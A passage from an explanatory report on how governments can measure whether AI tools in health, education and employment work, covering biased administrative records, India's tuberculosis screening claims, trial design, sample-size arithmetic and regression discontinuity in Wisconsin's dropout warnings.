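The comparison between individual patients has a different weakness. Doctors used the software for only 54% of patients, and at some hospitals they may have had to send it the scan themselves. They would be more likely to do that for a patient who might need a thrombectomy, which would make the software appear to lead to the procedure. Patients whose scans went through the software did have more severe strokes, and were also in better health beforehand. After the first set of adjustments, their odds of a thrombectomy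 were 57% higher than other patients' odds. A second method of balancing the groups reduced that to 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 58%.

The larger study therefore gives reasonable evidence that the software helped more people get a thrombectomy, and weaker evidence that it slightly improved recovery. The study appeared in December 2025, but in July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's page still gave the result from 40 patients.

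## Figures drawn from an agency's own records

Anyone checking whether India's tuberculosis tool prevented deaths will have to use Ni-kshay, the register in which health workers enter their own patients' results. Evaluators like such administrative data because the agency has already paid for them, they cover everyone who uses the service, and they arrive quickly. Kenya's education ministry gets figures three times a year for all of its roughly 20,000 government schools, according to the Center for Global Development's *Seeing Like a State in Africa* (2013). Household surveys are too small and too infrequent to show which of those schools needs another teacher.

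Some errors in these records are ordinary slips. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Strengthening State Capacity in Health with Administrative Data in Sierra Leone* reports that when researchers compared clinic registers there with a survey of children, one register had the correct immunisations for 72% of the children and another for 79%. Such errors make a comparison less precise but don't necessarily favour either side.

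Errors that come from how an agency works are more dangerous, because a new program can change their size. Staff often enter the numbers their managers use to judge them. Definitions also change. If 6 patients in 100 stop treatment for at least one month and 4 stop for at least two, an agency that switches from the one-month definition to the two-month one cuts its reported dropout rate by a third without keeping any more patients in treatment.

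Outcomes can also be missing more often for some people than for others. Suppose 40 of a job centre's 100 clients find work and tell the centre. The other 60 don't find work, and 40 of them stop coming. The centre knows what happened to only 60 people, so it records a success rate of 67%, although the true rate is 40%.

### Official test scores in Madhya Pradesh

The Indian state of Madhya Pradesh tests more than six million pupils a year in about 110,000 government schools. Teachers supervise and mark the tests in their own schools. The results don't affect pupils' promotion or teachers' pay, so nobody has an obvious reason to cheat.

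Singh and Berg (2024), in *Myths of Official Measurement*, checked the results against an independent retest. Pupils took the official test in January 2017. The following month, surveyors gave an unannounced test in 283 of the schools, using some of the same multiple-choice questions, and the research team had it marked centrally. In the official results, pupils answered 64% of the shared maths questions correctly, but in the retest they answered only 25% correctly. In Hindi the figures were 72% and 38%.

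Pupils may have forgotten some of the material or tried less hard the second time, but that can't explain most of the gap. Some middle-school classes had taken the official test with several versions of the question booklet and outside markers, which make cheating harder. Compared with other classes in the same schools, their gap was half as large in maths and a quarter as large in Hindi. Observers in some schools also saw pupils copying and teachers helping. About 53% of pupils were present for the retest, close to normal attendance in the state. Those pupils were slightly stronger than average, so the true inflation may be a little larger.

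The official scores were also misleading about progress. Between 2012–13 and 2016–17, the average rose from 57 to 69 out of 100, and the share of schools with failing grades fell from 21% to 3%. Over roughly the same period, an independent survey found that the share of third-grade pupils in government schools who could read a second-grade text rose only from 7% to 10%. A ministry that had introduced an AI tutor in 2013 could have cited the official trend as proof that the tutor worked.

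Teachers inflated weaker pupils' scores more, which can hide a real gain when an evaluator compares schools with and without a program. If they had inflated every score by the same amount, the error would have cancelled out in that comparison. Suppose a tutor raises a pupil's true score from 25 to 40, but the score her teacher reports rises only from 64 to 66. The official gain is 2 points instead of 15.

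The state could still use the records to find its weakest schools, though not to show how much pupils had learned. Schools' rankings were similar from year to year and correlated strongly with rankings based on the retest. Singh and Berg suggest that the rankings stayed reliable because officials cared about absolute scores. If the state began rewarding schools for their rank, teachers might start distorting the rankings too.

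### Enrolment and vaccination in Africa

Staff and governments have a stronger reason to misreport when money is at stake. Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared official statistics from African countries with household surveys, in which the parents who answer gain nothing by exaggerating. According to the Center for Global Development's summary, *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, growth in school enrolment across 46 surveys in 21 countries was 3.1 percentage points, or about a third, higher in the official data than in the surveys.

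When Kenya abolished primary school fees in 2003, for example, it began funding schools according to the number of pupils they reported. Official enrolment jumped that year, but two separate surveys showed no rise. Across the countries that abolished fees, the gap between official and survey figures averaged 2.4 points beforehand and grew by roughly 10 points afterwards. Surveys have errors too, but those errors would be unlikely to change just when schools gained a reason to exaggerate.

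From 2000 Gavi, an international vaccine fund, offered governments a fixed sum for each additional child they reported as immunised against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. Sandefur and Glassman estimate that this inflated reported coverage by 5% across 41 African countries. Their work built on a worldwide study described in the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), which put the payment at $20 a child. According to IHME, a health research institute at the university, countries in the scheme reported 13.9 million additional immunised children, while surveys indicated 7.4 million. At $20 each, the difference is worth $130 million. Eight of the 51 countries reported too small an increase.

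Governments gave donors inflated figures in the vaccination case, but in the enrolment case governments received the inflated figures from schools, so a minister can publish a false number in good faith.

The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF compare governments' vaccination figures with other evidence and correct them where necessary. In 1999 the average correction for low-income countries was less than one percentage point, but by 2017 it was a cut of six points, according to the Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism*. The cause is unclear, though stricter checking by the two organisations may explain part of the change.

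### When a tool changes the count

An AI tool can distort records even if everybody is honest, because it can change how an agency finds cases. Suppose 1,000 people in a district develop tuberculosis every year. Clinics that wait for patients to come in find 600 of them. The district then adds AI screening and finds 750. Recorded tuberculosis rises by 25%, although the number of people developing it hasn't changed.

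In India, recorded tuberculosis cases have risen while the disease itself has become less common. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Update on TB Mukt Bharat Abhiyan* (2025) cites WHO estimates that new cases fell 21% between 2015 and 2024, from 237 to 187 per 100,000 people, while the share of patients getting treatment rose from 53% to 92%. Multiplying each year's case rate by the share treated gives about 126 treated patients per 100,000 people in 2015 and 172 in 2024, an increase of 37%.

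Recorded deaths can mislead in the same way. A man who dies of undiagnosed tuberculosis does not appear in the register. If screening detects his disease a week before he dies, the register shows one more tuberculosis death, although the screening did him no harm.

Similar problems arise outside medicine. According to the Press Information Bureau, officials in one district of Maharashtra installed an AI-enabled machine that checks school meals against the official menu, and learned that many meals did not match it. With the machine, inspectors could record more bad meals even in a year when the food improved. Conversely, if an office's new chatbot made the complaints desk harder to reach, recorded complaints would fall as the service got worse.

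### When AI decides whom to inspect

Between July 2025 and March 2026, health workers X-rayed 168,568 people in Delhi's slums. An AI reader made by Qure.ai flagged 18,377 of them as possibly having tuberculosis. Of those, 16,866 completed a molecular test, which confirmed the disease in 877, according to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026). The result is useful because many people with tuberculosis lack the symptoms that health workers usually ask about.

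The program offered the molecular test only to people the tool had flagged, so it has a good estimate of how often a flagged person is ill (5.2%), but not of how many ill people the tool missed among the other 150,191. The table shows how much this gap matters. It excludes the 1,511 flagged people who did not complete a test.

| Assumed tuberculosis rate among unflagged people | Patients missed | Share of patients found |
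|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 75 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 150 | 85% |
| 0.3% | 451 | 66% |

The same gap in the records can make a trend impossible to interpret. If 1,000 of a city's 10,000 restaurants have serious hygiene faults, inspectors who visit 1,000 at random in a year would find about 100 of the faulty ones. With an AI tool choosing the 1,000, they might find 300 in the first year and 200 in the next. Kitchens may have become cleaner, or the faults may now be in restaurants that the tool rates as safe. The inspection records fit both explanations, because nobody visited the other 9,000. If the developers retrain the tool on those records, they will add no new information about the kinds of restaurant it does not select.

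### India's claim of 12–16% more cases found

In March 2025 India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare told parliament that the Cough Against TB app had shown "an additional yield of 12-16%" where health workers used it. The app gives each person a risk score based on the sound of their cough and their reported symptoms, according to Wadhwani AI's *Community health officers lead the charge for statewide AI-based TB screening*.

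The claim became broader in February 2026, when the Press Information Bureau listed a "12–16% increase in case detection" among the results of AI tools in national health programs, without limiting it to any area. Four days later a health minister, Anupriya Patel, credited AI-enabled handheld X-ray machines and computer-aided detection with about 16% more cases, as The Free Press Journal (2026) reported. The X-ray tools may have separately produced an increase of that size. But the bureau's document gives no detection figure for DeepCXR, the X-ray reader it lists among the government's tools, and the 30% improvement it credits to Qure.ai does not match Patel's figure.

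The cough app cannot have raised national detection by 12%. Health workers used it to screen just over 162,000 people between March 2023 and November 2025, according to a ministerial answer reported in MedBound Times' *AI-Based Diagnostic Tools Boosting TB, Diabetes Care*. India diagnosed 2.618 million tuberculosis patients in 2024, according to The Wire's *India records 21% drop in TB incidence*. For the app to have raised that year's total by 12%, it would have had to find about 280,000 extra patients, far more than the number of people screened with it in 33 months.

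A rough calculation suggests a much smaller number. By July 2025 the app had identified about 20,800 possible cases among 122,000 people, according to Wadhwani AI. If 5.2% of those possible cases had tuberculosis, as in Delhi, there were about 1,080 patients. A 12–16% increase would account for 116 to 149 of them. Even if the true rate were several times higher than Delhi's, the extra patients would still number in the hundreds.

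Neither the ministry's answer nor the developer's web page explains how anyone measured the increase. One sound method would be to screen the same people with both the app and the usual symptom questions, then test everyone whom either one flags. If the questions lead to 100 patients and the app adds 14, the additional yield is 14%. The evaluators should also report how many extra tests this took, because testing more people will find more patients however a program chooses whom to test.

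A before-and-after comparison of recorded cases would be much weaker, because the national screening campaign that began in December 2024 could have raised the count in any district.

### From more diagnoses to fewer deaths

Early treatment can save a patient's life and protect the people around her, but the number of extra diagnoses doesn't show how many lives screening saved. Suppose screening finds 100 extra patients, of whom 60 would have gone to a clinic within a few months anyway. Of the other 40, 8 would have died without treatment, and treatment saves 6 of them. The screening has then prevented those 6 deaths, plus any among the 60 who would have died because of the delay and any among people the patients would have infected. If half of the 100 never start treatment, the benefit could be half as large.

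The number of deaths that screening prevents also depends on which patients it finds. India's screening campaign had found 4.864 million cases by November 2026, including 1.497 million in people without symptoms, according to Open Magazine's *India's TB Mortality Fell 38%* (2026). People without symptoms are probably less likely to die soon, so an extra diagnosis among them may prevent fewer deaths, though it could still prevent many infections.

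National death rates can't settle the question. WHO estimates that India's tuberculosis death rate fell by 38% between 2015 and 2025, compared with 35% worldwide, but most of that decade came before the screening campaign. The trend in new cases is provisional, and WHO expects to update its estimates for India in early 2027, after analysing district-level data, according to IANS's *Tuberculosis deaths decline 38 pc in India since 2015* (2026).

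### How to make the records trustworthy

The best-tested way to detect false records is to measure a random sample again without warning. In Madhya Pradesh, rechecking 283 schools exposed a problem in a system of 110,000. The precision of the estimate depends far more on the size of the sample than on the size of the register. If about 10% of entries are wrong, rechecking 400 chosen at random will estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points, whether the register has 100,000 entries or ten million. A team that saves on travel by checking many entries at a few clinics will need a larger sample, because errors at the same clinic tend to be alike.

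Rechecking an agency's records can be inexpensive. *Phone-based assessment data* (Gupta et al.) found that pupils in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh performed similarly when tested by phone and in person. A health agency could likewise phone a random sample of patients to ask whether they finished treatment, and visit some of those who don't answer.

Making records harder to falsify also works. Singh (2020), in *Myths of Official Measurement*, ran an experiment in more than 2,400 schools in the state of Andhra Pradesh. In 768 of them, school staff gave fourth-grade pupils a test on paper. In the other 1,694, a local education official brought tablets for pupils to take the same test on. A statistical check for suspicious answers, such as many identical mistakes in one classroom, flagged 38–43% of the paper classrooms and 2–5% of the tablet ones. An independent retest at 117 schools showed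 that the paper scores were 16 to 20 points too high, while the tablet scores were roughly accurate.

The experiment tested the tablets and the visiting official together, so it can't show which mattered more. Using an outsider may well have helped. Singh cites an earlier study of industrial pollution in which assigning external auditors reduced false reports of emissions.

An agency should also settle its definitions and methods before a program starts. If Andhra Pradesh switched every school from paper tests to tablets, reported scores would drop by 16 to 20 points even if pupils had learned just as much as before. An agency that has to change its method, such as by replacing a questionnaire with an AI screening tool, should use both the old and new methods for a year, at least in a random sample of places, to measure how much the switch itself changes the results.

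Independent surveys are another check, but an imperfect one. Collins et al. (2024), in *Survey measurement of vaccine acceptance and uptake in LMICs*, compared 11 survey measures of vaccination across 14 countries. Estimates of vaccine acceptance in the same country at the same time could differ by 20 percentage points or more. Self-reported vaccination rates were typically much higher than official records suggested. When a survey and a register disagree, the evaluator therefore has to ask who had a reason to exaggerate and, if possible, check some cases against a third source, such as a vaccination card.

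A random sample can show what a screening tool misses, as it can for the payments a fraud tool lets through. In Delhi, giving the molecular test to 5,000 randomly chosen unflagged people would have raised the number of tests by about 30%. It would probably have found about 5 patients if 0.1% of unflagged people had the disease, and about 15 if 0.3% did. That would have been enough to estimate roughly how many patients the tool had missed, and the program could have offered treatment to those it found.

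## How to build a valid comparison group

Even with accurate records, a ministry needs a comparison group, and the most reliable way to get one is to choose it at random. Few governments can launch an AI program everywhere on the same day, so some people have to wait anyway, and a ministry can choose them at random. This weakens the objection, which officials often raise, that a random comparison group means refusing help to people who need it. J-PAL's *Real-World Challenges* points out that if everyone gets a program at once, there is no control group.

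### A lottery for scarce licences

J-PAL's *How to Randomize* suggests a lottery when a program has more eligible people than places. For example, a department with 5,000 licences for an AI assistant and 12,000 applicants can draw 5,000 names at random and use the other 7,000 people as a control group. Those 7,000 can have licences the following year. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions could have held such a lottery for its Copilot licences.

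The lottery randomises the offer of a licence. Comparing all winners, including those who never open the tool, with all losers gives the intention-to-treat effect for people who apply. Staff who did not apply may gain less, and this trial can't measure the difference.

A manager who swaps a lottery winner for a keener colleague brings back selection bias, so somebody outside the department should make the draw and keep the list. Winners may also use the tool to help losers with their work, which shrinks the measured effect. If 80% of winners answer a survey and only 50% of losers do, the respondents are no longer two similar groups. Administrative data avoid this problem because they cover both groups equally. *Randomization choices*, a manual by a team that tests policy ideas with government agencies, says the team runs a randomised trial in most cases and usually measures outcomes with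 existing administrative data.

### A random order of rollout

If a program reaches districts in stages, the ministry can randomise the order. Suppose 60 districts get an AI tutor this January and another 60 get it next January. For a year, the second 60 are the control group, and comparing the two groups gives an estimate of the effect of having the tutor for up to 12 months. J-PAL's lecture describes a public works program in Addis Ababa that expanded across randomly selected neighbourhoods, which let researchers measure its direct and indirect effects. India's tuberculosis tool also spread gradually, so a lottery could have set the order.

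*Random assignment*, a guide to trial design, warns that people in a control group may change their behaviour if they expect to get the program later, so the group may no longer show what would have happened without it. A school that expects an AI tutor next year might put off hiring a maths teacher, which would make the tutor look better than it is. The design also measures only short-term effects, because the control group disappears when the last districts join. And if a politician moves a struggling district to the front of the queue, the evaluator should still analyse it in the place the lottery gave it.

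A lottery can sometimes create a comparison group without making anyone wait for a program. American researchers testing Success for All, a whole-school teaching program, struggled to recruit schools, because a school that lost the draw would get nothing and schools that failed to improve risked penalties under federal law. *On randomized experimentation in education* (Raudenbush, 2018) describes their solution. Every school got the program, but a lottery decided whether it began in kindergarten or in third grade, and it then moved up one grade each year. Each group of schools served as the control for the other group's starting grade. A ministry could similarly give half its schools an AI tutor for maths and the other half one for science, provided that help in one subject doesn't affect results in the other.

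### Random encouragement to use an open service

If anyone can already use a chatbot, a ministry can randomise who gets a letter, a phone call or a small incentive to try it, rather than who gets access.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employment ministry picks 10,000 of 20,000 jobseekers at random and sends them a letter about its careers chatbot. In the letter group, 35% use the chatbot, compared with 20% of the others. Six months later 43% of the letter group have jobs, compared with 41.5% of the others. The difference of 1.5 percentage points is the intention-to-treat effect of the letter. The effect of the chatbot itself follows from a division:

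effect on users = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share using it in the offered group − share using it in the control group)

The letter led 15 people in every 100 to use the chatbot. If it changed nothing for the other 85, those 15 account for all of the extra 1.5 jobs per 100 people, so using the chatbot raised their employment rate by 1.5 ÷ 0.15, or 10 percentage points. The same formula works for a lottery in which some losers get the tool anyway.

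The division relies on several assumptions. The letter must affect employment only through the chatbot. If it also reminded people to send off applications, and that alone added 0.5 points, the chatbot's effect would be 1.0 ÷ 0.15, or 6.7 points. The letter must not put anyone off using the chatbot. It must clearly change how many people use it, because dividing by a number near zero magnifies every error. One group's use must not change the other group's results. If jobseekers with the letter take vacancies that the others would have filled, the effect looks too large. J-PAL calls this displacement and suggests measuring it by varying the share of people who get the program across communities.

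Even if all these assumptions hold, the 10-point estimate is only for the people the letter persuaded. The effect may differ for the 20% who would have used the chatbot anyway, and for the 65% who ignored the letter and would have to use the chatbot if the ministry made it compulsory. The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.5-point difference runs from about 0.1 to 2.9 points, so the effect on the people the letter persuaded could be from 1 to 19 points.

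### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The smallest effect that a trial can detect with that power is what J-PAL calls the minimum detectable effect. With two equal groups, or arms, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect that the trial should be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which is 1 if d is measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, because when a program has no effect, chance alone puts the estimate more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in 5% of trials. Adding 0.84 gives a real effect of size d an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold. The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both arms' averages.

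To detect an effect of 0.2 SD, a trial needs 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04, or 392 people per arm. Halving the effect to 0.1 SD quadruples the number to about 1,570 per arm.

A ministry often has to randomise whole schools, clinics or districts (clusters). Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, explain that this is necessary when nobody can cleanly limit an algorithm to particular people in a hospital or school. Randomising clusters also matters when AI allocates a scarce resource. If a nurse can make 20 visits a week and an AI tool directs more of those visits to patients in the program group, control patients at the same clinic lose visits. The trial would then count their loss as part of the tool's benefit.

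Randomising clusters takes more people, because pupils at one school share teachers and neighbourhoods, so each extra pupil there adds less information. The symbol ρ (rho), or intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike they are. It is 0 if pupils at the same school are no more alike than pupils at different schools, and 1 if they all get the same result. With m people measured in each cluster, the sample must grow by this factor, which Jakiela, in *Clustering*, a university lecture, calls the design effect:

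1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 40 pupils per school and a ρ of 0.15, the factor is 1 + 39 × 0.15, or 6.85. The trial now needs about 2,690 pupils, or 68 schools, per arm. The table shows how the numbers change for the same 0.2 SD effect.

| People per cluster (m) | ρ | Factor | People per arm | Clusters per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01 | 1.39 | 540 | 14 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 2.56 | 1,000 | 26 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 6.85 | 2,690 | 68 |
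| 20 | 0.15 | 3.85 | 1,510 | 76 |
| 80 | 0.15 | 12.85 | 5,040 | 63 |

The two lowest values of ρ are real values from Jakiela's lecture, for small firms' assets and bank borrowing in neighbourhoods of Hyderabad. The last two rows show that testing more pupils at each school helps much less than adding schools. Increasing the number of pupils tested per school from 20 to 80 would more than triple the total number of tests but reduce the number of schools needed by only 13 per arm. 3ie (2019), an organisation that supports impact evaluations, publishes a manual and a free calculator for these calculations.

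Low use increases the required sample size further. If only 40% of people use a tool, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.4 times the effect on users, and the sample must be 1 ÷ 0.4², or 6.25, times as large. The careers letter raised use by only 15 percentage points, so detecting an effect of 0.2 SD on the people it persuaded would take about 17,400 people per arm. Encouragement trials therefore suit large digital services whose outcomes are already in administrative data.

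The same arithmetic shows how large a trial India would need to test its claim that AI cut adverse tuberculosis outcomes by 27%. Suppose that 6.8% of patients have adverse outcomes without the tool, that each district treats 3,000 patients a year, and that ρ is 0.005. Detecting a 27% fall would require about 14 districts per arm, plus a few more because the formula slightly underestimates the number needed when there are few clusters. Detecting an 8% fall would require about 170 districts per arm, which is still possible because India has more than 700 districts.

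### Comparing trends in a staggered rollout

If a program has already spread without a lottery, evaluators can look for a natural experiment, in which a rule or a staggered rollout has created a comparable group. Difference-in-differences is a common method for staggered rollouts. It subtracts the change in places without the program from the change in places with it:

effect = (after − before, with the program) − (after − before, without it)

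In the English study of stroke software, the share of patients who had a clot removed rose by 2.3 percentage points at hospitals that got the software and by 1.0 point at the others, so the difference-in-differences is 1.3 points.

The two groups of hospitals can start at different levels under this method, but it relies on parallel trends, the assumption that without the software both groups would have changed by the same amount. The earlier estimate of 0.9 points relied on the assumption that both would have grown by the same percentage. Nobody can observe which assumption is right, so an evaluator should choose one before seeing the results and report how much the estimate would change under the other.

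The parallel trends assumption is more believable if the two groups' outcomes moved together for several years before the launch. Wilder and Zhou recommend that evaluators at least publish those earlier trends, along with any change in the mix of people served. Even then, the effect of another policy introduced in the same places at the same time can be mistaken for the program's effect.

Staggered rollouts have a less obvious problem. Suppose District A gets a tool in 2024 and District B gets it in 2025. In each district, the tool cuts failed treatments by 1 per 100 patients in its first year of use and by 3 per 100 in its second.

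| Failures per 100 patients (invented) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| District A (tool from 2024) | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| District B (tool from 2025) | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Between 2024 and 2025, failures per 100 patients fell by 1 in District B and by 2 in District A. An evaluator who used A as the comparison for B would conclude that the tool had caused one extra failure per 100 patients in B. The comparison district has to be one that does not yet have the tool.

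### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Many AI tools give each person a score and flag everyone beyond a cut-off. This allows another kind of natural experiment, called regression discontinuity. A patient who scores 79 is much like one who scores 81, but if the cut-off is 80, only one of them gets extra attention. A sudden jump in outcomes at the cut-off is therefore probably an effect of the flag.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* to study the state's Dropout Early Warning System. Wisconsin's education department ran the system from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system predicted each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time from more than 40 facts about the pupil and school, such as attendance, test scores and family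 income. Schools could see this probability and a label of low, moderate or high risk. Counsellors mainly used the predictions to decide which new ninth-graders to help first.

The researchers had predictions and outcomes for about 215,000 eighth-graders in four year groups. The system predicted on-time graduation well. About 97% of pupils labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and under 70% of those labeled high-risk.

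To set the label, the system added a margin of about 0.03 on either side of each pupil's predicted probability. Pupils got the high-risk label if even the upper figure was below 0.785. In practice, a prediction of 0.754 usually meant high risk and 0.756 meant moderate risk. Perdomo and colleagues took the 1,888 pupils whose upper figure was within 0.01 of the cut-off and estimated, in simple form:

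graduated = a + b × (high-risk label) + c × (distance from cut-off) + d × (distance × label) + error

"Graduated" is 1 for pupils who finished on time and 0 for the rest. The terms with c and d account for pupils with higher predictions graduating more often, and let the slope of that relationship differ on the two sides of the cut-off. The jump in the graduation rate at the cut-off is b.

The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. That gain would be large, roughly the gap between a school at the 35th percentile of graduation rates and one at the 85th, but the data are also compatible with no gain. Moving from a low-risk to a moderate-risk label had an estimated effect of 2.2 points, and that interval also includes zero.

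The comparison looks sound. Scores did not bunch on one side of the cut-off, as they might have if someone had been moving pupils across it, and pupils on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds. The analysis covered only districts that logged in to the system at least once a year, so districts that ignored it can't explain the result. But the size of the estimate depends on the width of the band around the cut-off. It fell to 2.4 points when the researchers doubled the width and rose to 5.7 when they halved it.

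The study's main limitation is low statistical power. Few of the 215,000 pupils were near the cut-off, and the width of the interval implies that the study could reliably detect only an effect of about 10 points or more. If the state had assigned the label to borderline pupils by lottery, about 770 pupils per arm would have been enough to detect a rise from 83% to 88%. The study also measures only the effect of the label. A counsellor who looked at the predictions themselves would have treated 0.754 and 0.756 alike, so any benefit from using them would not appear as a jump at the cut-off. After nearly a decade of accurate predictions, the state still had no firm evidence that the system had helped pupils, although these limitations mean the results don't prove that it failed.

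Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools lacked the guidance and resources to turn a warning into effective help. The department recommended starting with high-risk pupils, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that the department gave no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did. As a result, nobody can now tell which warnings led to any help, such as tutoring.

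Identifying the pupils may not have been the obstacle. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produced 10% of its dropouts. The researchers built a second model that used only facts about schools and districts. Among the 11% of pupils it rated most at risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% for a model that also used facts about individuals. If help raises every such pupil's chances by 5 percentage points, helping either group produces the same number of extra graduates. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site, that using data on whole schools or districts was also "much more actionable". But this approach would miss struggling pupils at good schools, and the equal result depends on help working equally well for both groups. If help works best for the pupils most at risk, the individual predictions are more useful.

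India could run the same analysis on its tuberculosis tool, which flags the 20% of patients with the highest risk scores. If the tool scored all 2.5 million patients treated each year, about 50,000 would fall within one percentile of the cut-off. The estimate would include the effect of any food kits given only to flagged patients.

### What an average effect in one place supports

A trial can show that a program worked where it was tested without showing that it will work anywhere else. *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), by the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, is the best-known version of this criticism. They argue that a trial at best gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect in its own sample, which often consists of whoever was willing or convenient to recruit. Applying the result to other people takes a separate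 argument that the trial alone can't supply.

Their main reason is that programs depend on what they call support factors. Paying parents to take children to a clinic can't improve health where no clinic functions. Across 29 estimates, payments with such conditions changed school attendance by between −8 and +38 percentage points. The effect of an AI tool that flags patients would vary in the same way. Suppose the tool prevents 10 failed treatments per 1,000 patients where nurses have time for extra visits and none where they don't. A trial in a state where 80% of patients live in areas with spare nurse time would find an average of 8 per 1,000, and a trial in a state where 20% do would find 2. Both results would be correct, but neither would predict the other state's average well.

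Repeating a trial does not remove the problem. Deaton and Cartwright illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that learns from long experience to expect food from the farmer every morning, until he wrings its neck at Christmas. A randomised trial of the farmer's visits would have led to the same mistake, because it would not have shown why he fed the chicken.

Standard tests can produce too many false positives when outcomes are measured in money, because a few people may gain enormously. In one simulation where the true average effect was zero, these tests found a significant effect in 14% of trials with 25 people per arm, instead of the expected 5%. With 500 per arm the figure was 6%, so this is mainly a concern for small trials.

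Raudenbush, who studies education, agrees with much of this. He points to a Tennessee trial in 79 schools, which found that smaller classes raised reading and maths scores. California then spent about a billion dollars on smaller classes, had to find many new teachers quickly, and got disappointing results. But he defends trials for programs that somebody has deliberately set up, because without random assignment an evaluator has to assume that the measured characteristics account for all the selection bias. He thinks natural experiments often need no lottery and are easier to generalise from, since they can cover entire populations. In *Comments On*, a reply to the paper, Imbens (2018) credits randomised experiments and related methods with making empirical economics far more credible than it was before the mid-1980s, and worries that the criticism could undo some of that. Deaton writes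 in a later essay, *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, that the two sides have learned from each other, "at least to an extent".

The criticism is right about the limits of a single average, but it gives a ministry no reason to prefer a before-and-after figure. Deaton and Cartwright say that non-experimental findings are just as hard to transfer, and a before-and-after figure may also be wrong for the place where it was measured. To follow their advice, a ministry can record support factors, such as nurses per patient, and report the effect separately for places where they are scarce and places where they are plentiful. Unlike most researchers, the ministry also has a list of every district where it might use the program. If it draws the trial districts at random from that list, the average effect applies to the whole list, as long as the program runs the same way everywhere and one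 district's results don't depend on another's.

### Controls who already use AI

Trials of AI programs are on track to make up a fifth of those added to two large economics registries in 2026, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier, according to the Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026). In many of these trials, people in the control group can get something similar free on their phones. The result may then reflect the difference between the AI tool that researchers hand out and the AI that people are "silently" adopting.

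Suppose 80% of pupils who are offered a government AI tutor use it, and it raises their scores by 0.25 SD. If no control pupils use AI, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.2 SD. If 40% of control pupils use a public chatbot that works equally well, the effect falls to 0.1 SD, and the trial needs four times as many pupils to detect it.

The smaller figure correctly measures what the program adds to the help people can already get, as in the child development trial. The 0.2 figure is the effect the tutor would have if pupils had no other AI.

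If the two tools are not equally good, dividing by the difference in use does not recover the 0.25 SD effect on users. Suppose the public chatbot tends to give pupils the answers and raises scores by only 0.05 SD. The intention-to-treat effect is 0.20 − 0.02, or 0.18 SD. Dividing this by the 40-point difference in AI use gives 0.45 SD, nearly twice the tutor's true effect.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists unsanctioned AI use in the control group among the main threats to randomised trials of AI, along with spillovers within teams and classes. It advises evaluators to choose the unit of randomisation according to how people affect one another, to monitor who uses which AI tools, and to fix the model version. For the tutor, that means randomising by school, because classmates share tools, and regularly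 asking pupils in both groups which AI they use. Banning chatbots in the control schools would be hard to enforce, and the result would apply to conditions that no longer exist. Dropping control pupils who use chatbots would be worse, because it would remove the keenest pupils from only one group.

As public use of AI grows, the same AI tutor may add less each year. A trial report should therefore give the control group's AI use next to the main result, with the dates.

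### Comparing AI with a simpler alternative

A new AI tool often arrives with extra staff, training or money, and a trial that compares the whole package with usual practice can't show which part worked. Wilder and Zhou recommend comparing AI predictions with simple ones based on a single variable, to see how much the more complex model adds. A trial can do this by adding a third arm that uses the simple predictions. In a hypothetical tuberculosis trial, for example, nurses would make the same number of extra patient visits in the second and third arms.

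| Arm | Failed treatments per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Usual care | 70 |
| Extra visits, patients chosen by a simple rule | 58 |
| Extra visits, patients chosen by AI | 55 |

The package with AI prevents 15 failures per 1,000 patients. Visits with the simple rule would have prevented 12 of them, so the AI adds 3. A ministry that left out the simple-rule arm might credit all 15 to AI and cut the nurses' hours to pay for more software.

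The Center for Global Development recommends another arm to test a version of the program that a government could realistically run everywhere. This version might use a cheaper model or one that works on most phones, or it might have an ordinary official supervise instead of the research team.

Extra arms cost money, and small differences take very large samples to detect. Before adjusting for clusters, a trial would need about 4,100 patients per arm to detect the 15-failure difference, and about 93,000 to detect the 3 additional failures that the AI prevents. Many ministries could not run a trial that large. But a trial with about 6,500 patients per arm could detect the 12 failures prevented by the visits and the simple rule, which a ministry could introduce without buying any AI.

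## What randomised trials of AI services have found

Few AI services have yet undergone a randomised trial. The web page for J-PAL's *Project AI Evidence (PAIE)*, which funds such trials, says there is "very little rigorous evidence" on where and how AI can affect social outcomes. The completed trials cover schools, clinics, government offices and small businesses. Most tested models that developers have since replaced, and only a few took place inside a government agency.

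### Maths lessons with Gemini in Sierra Leone

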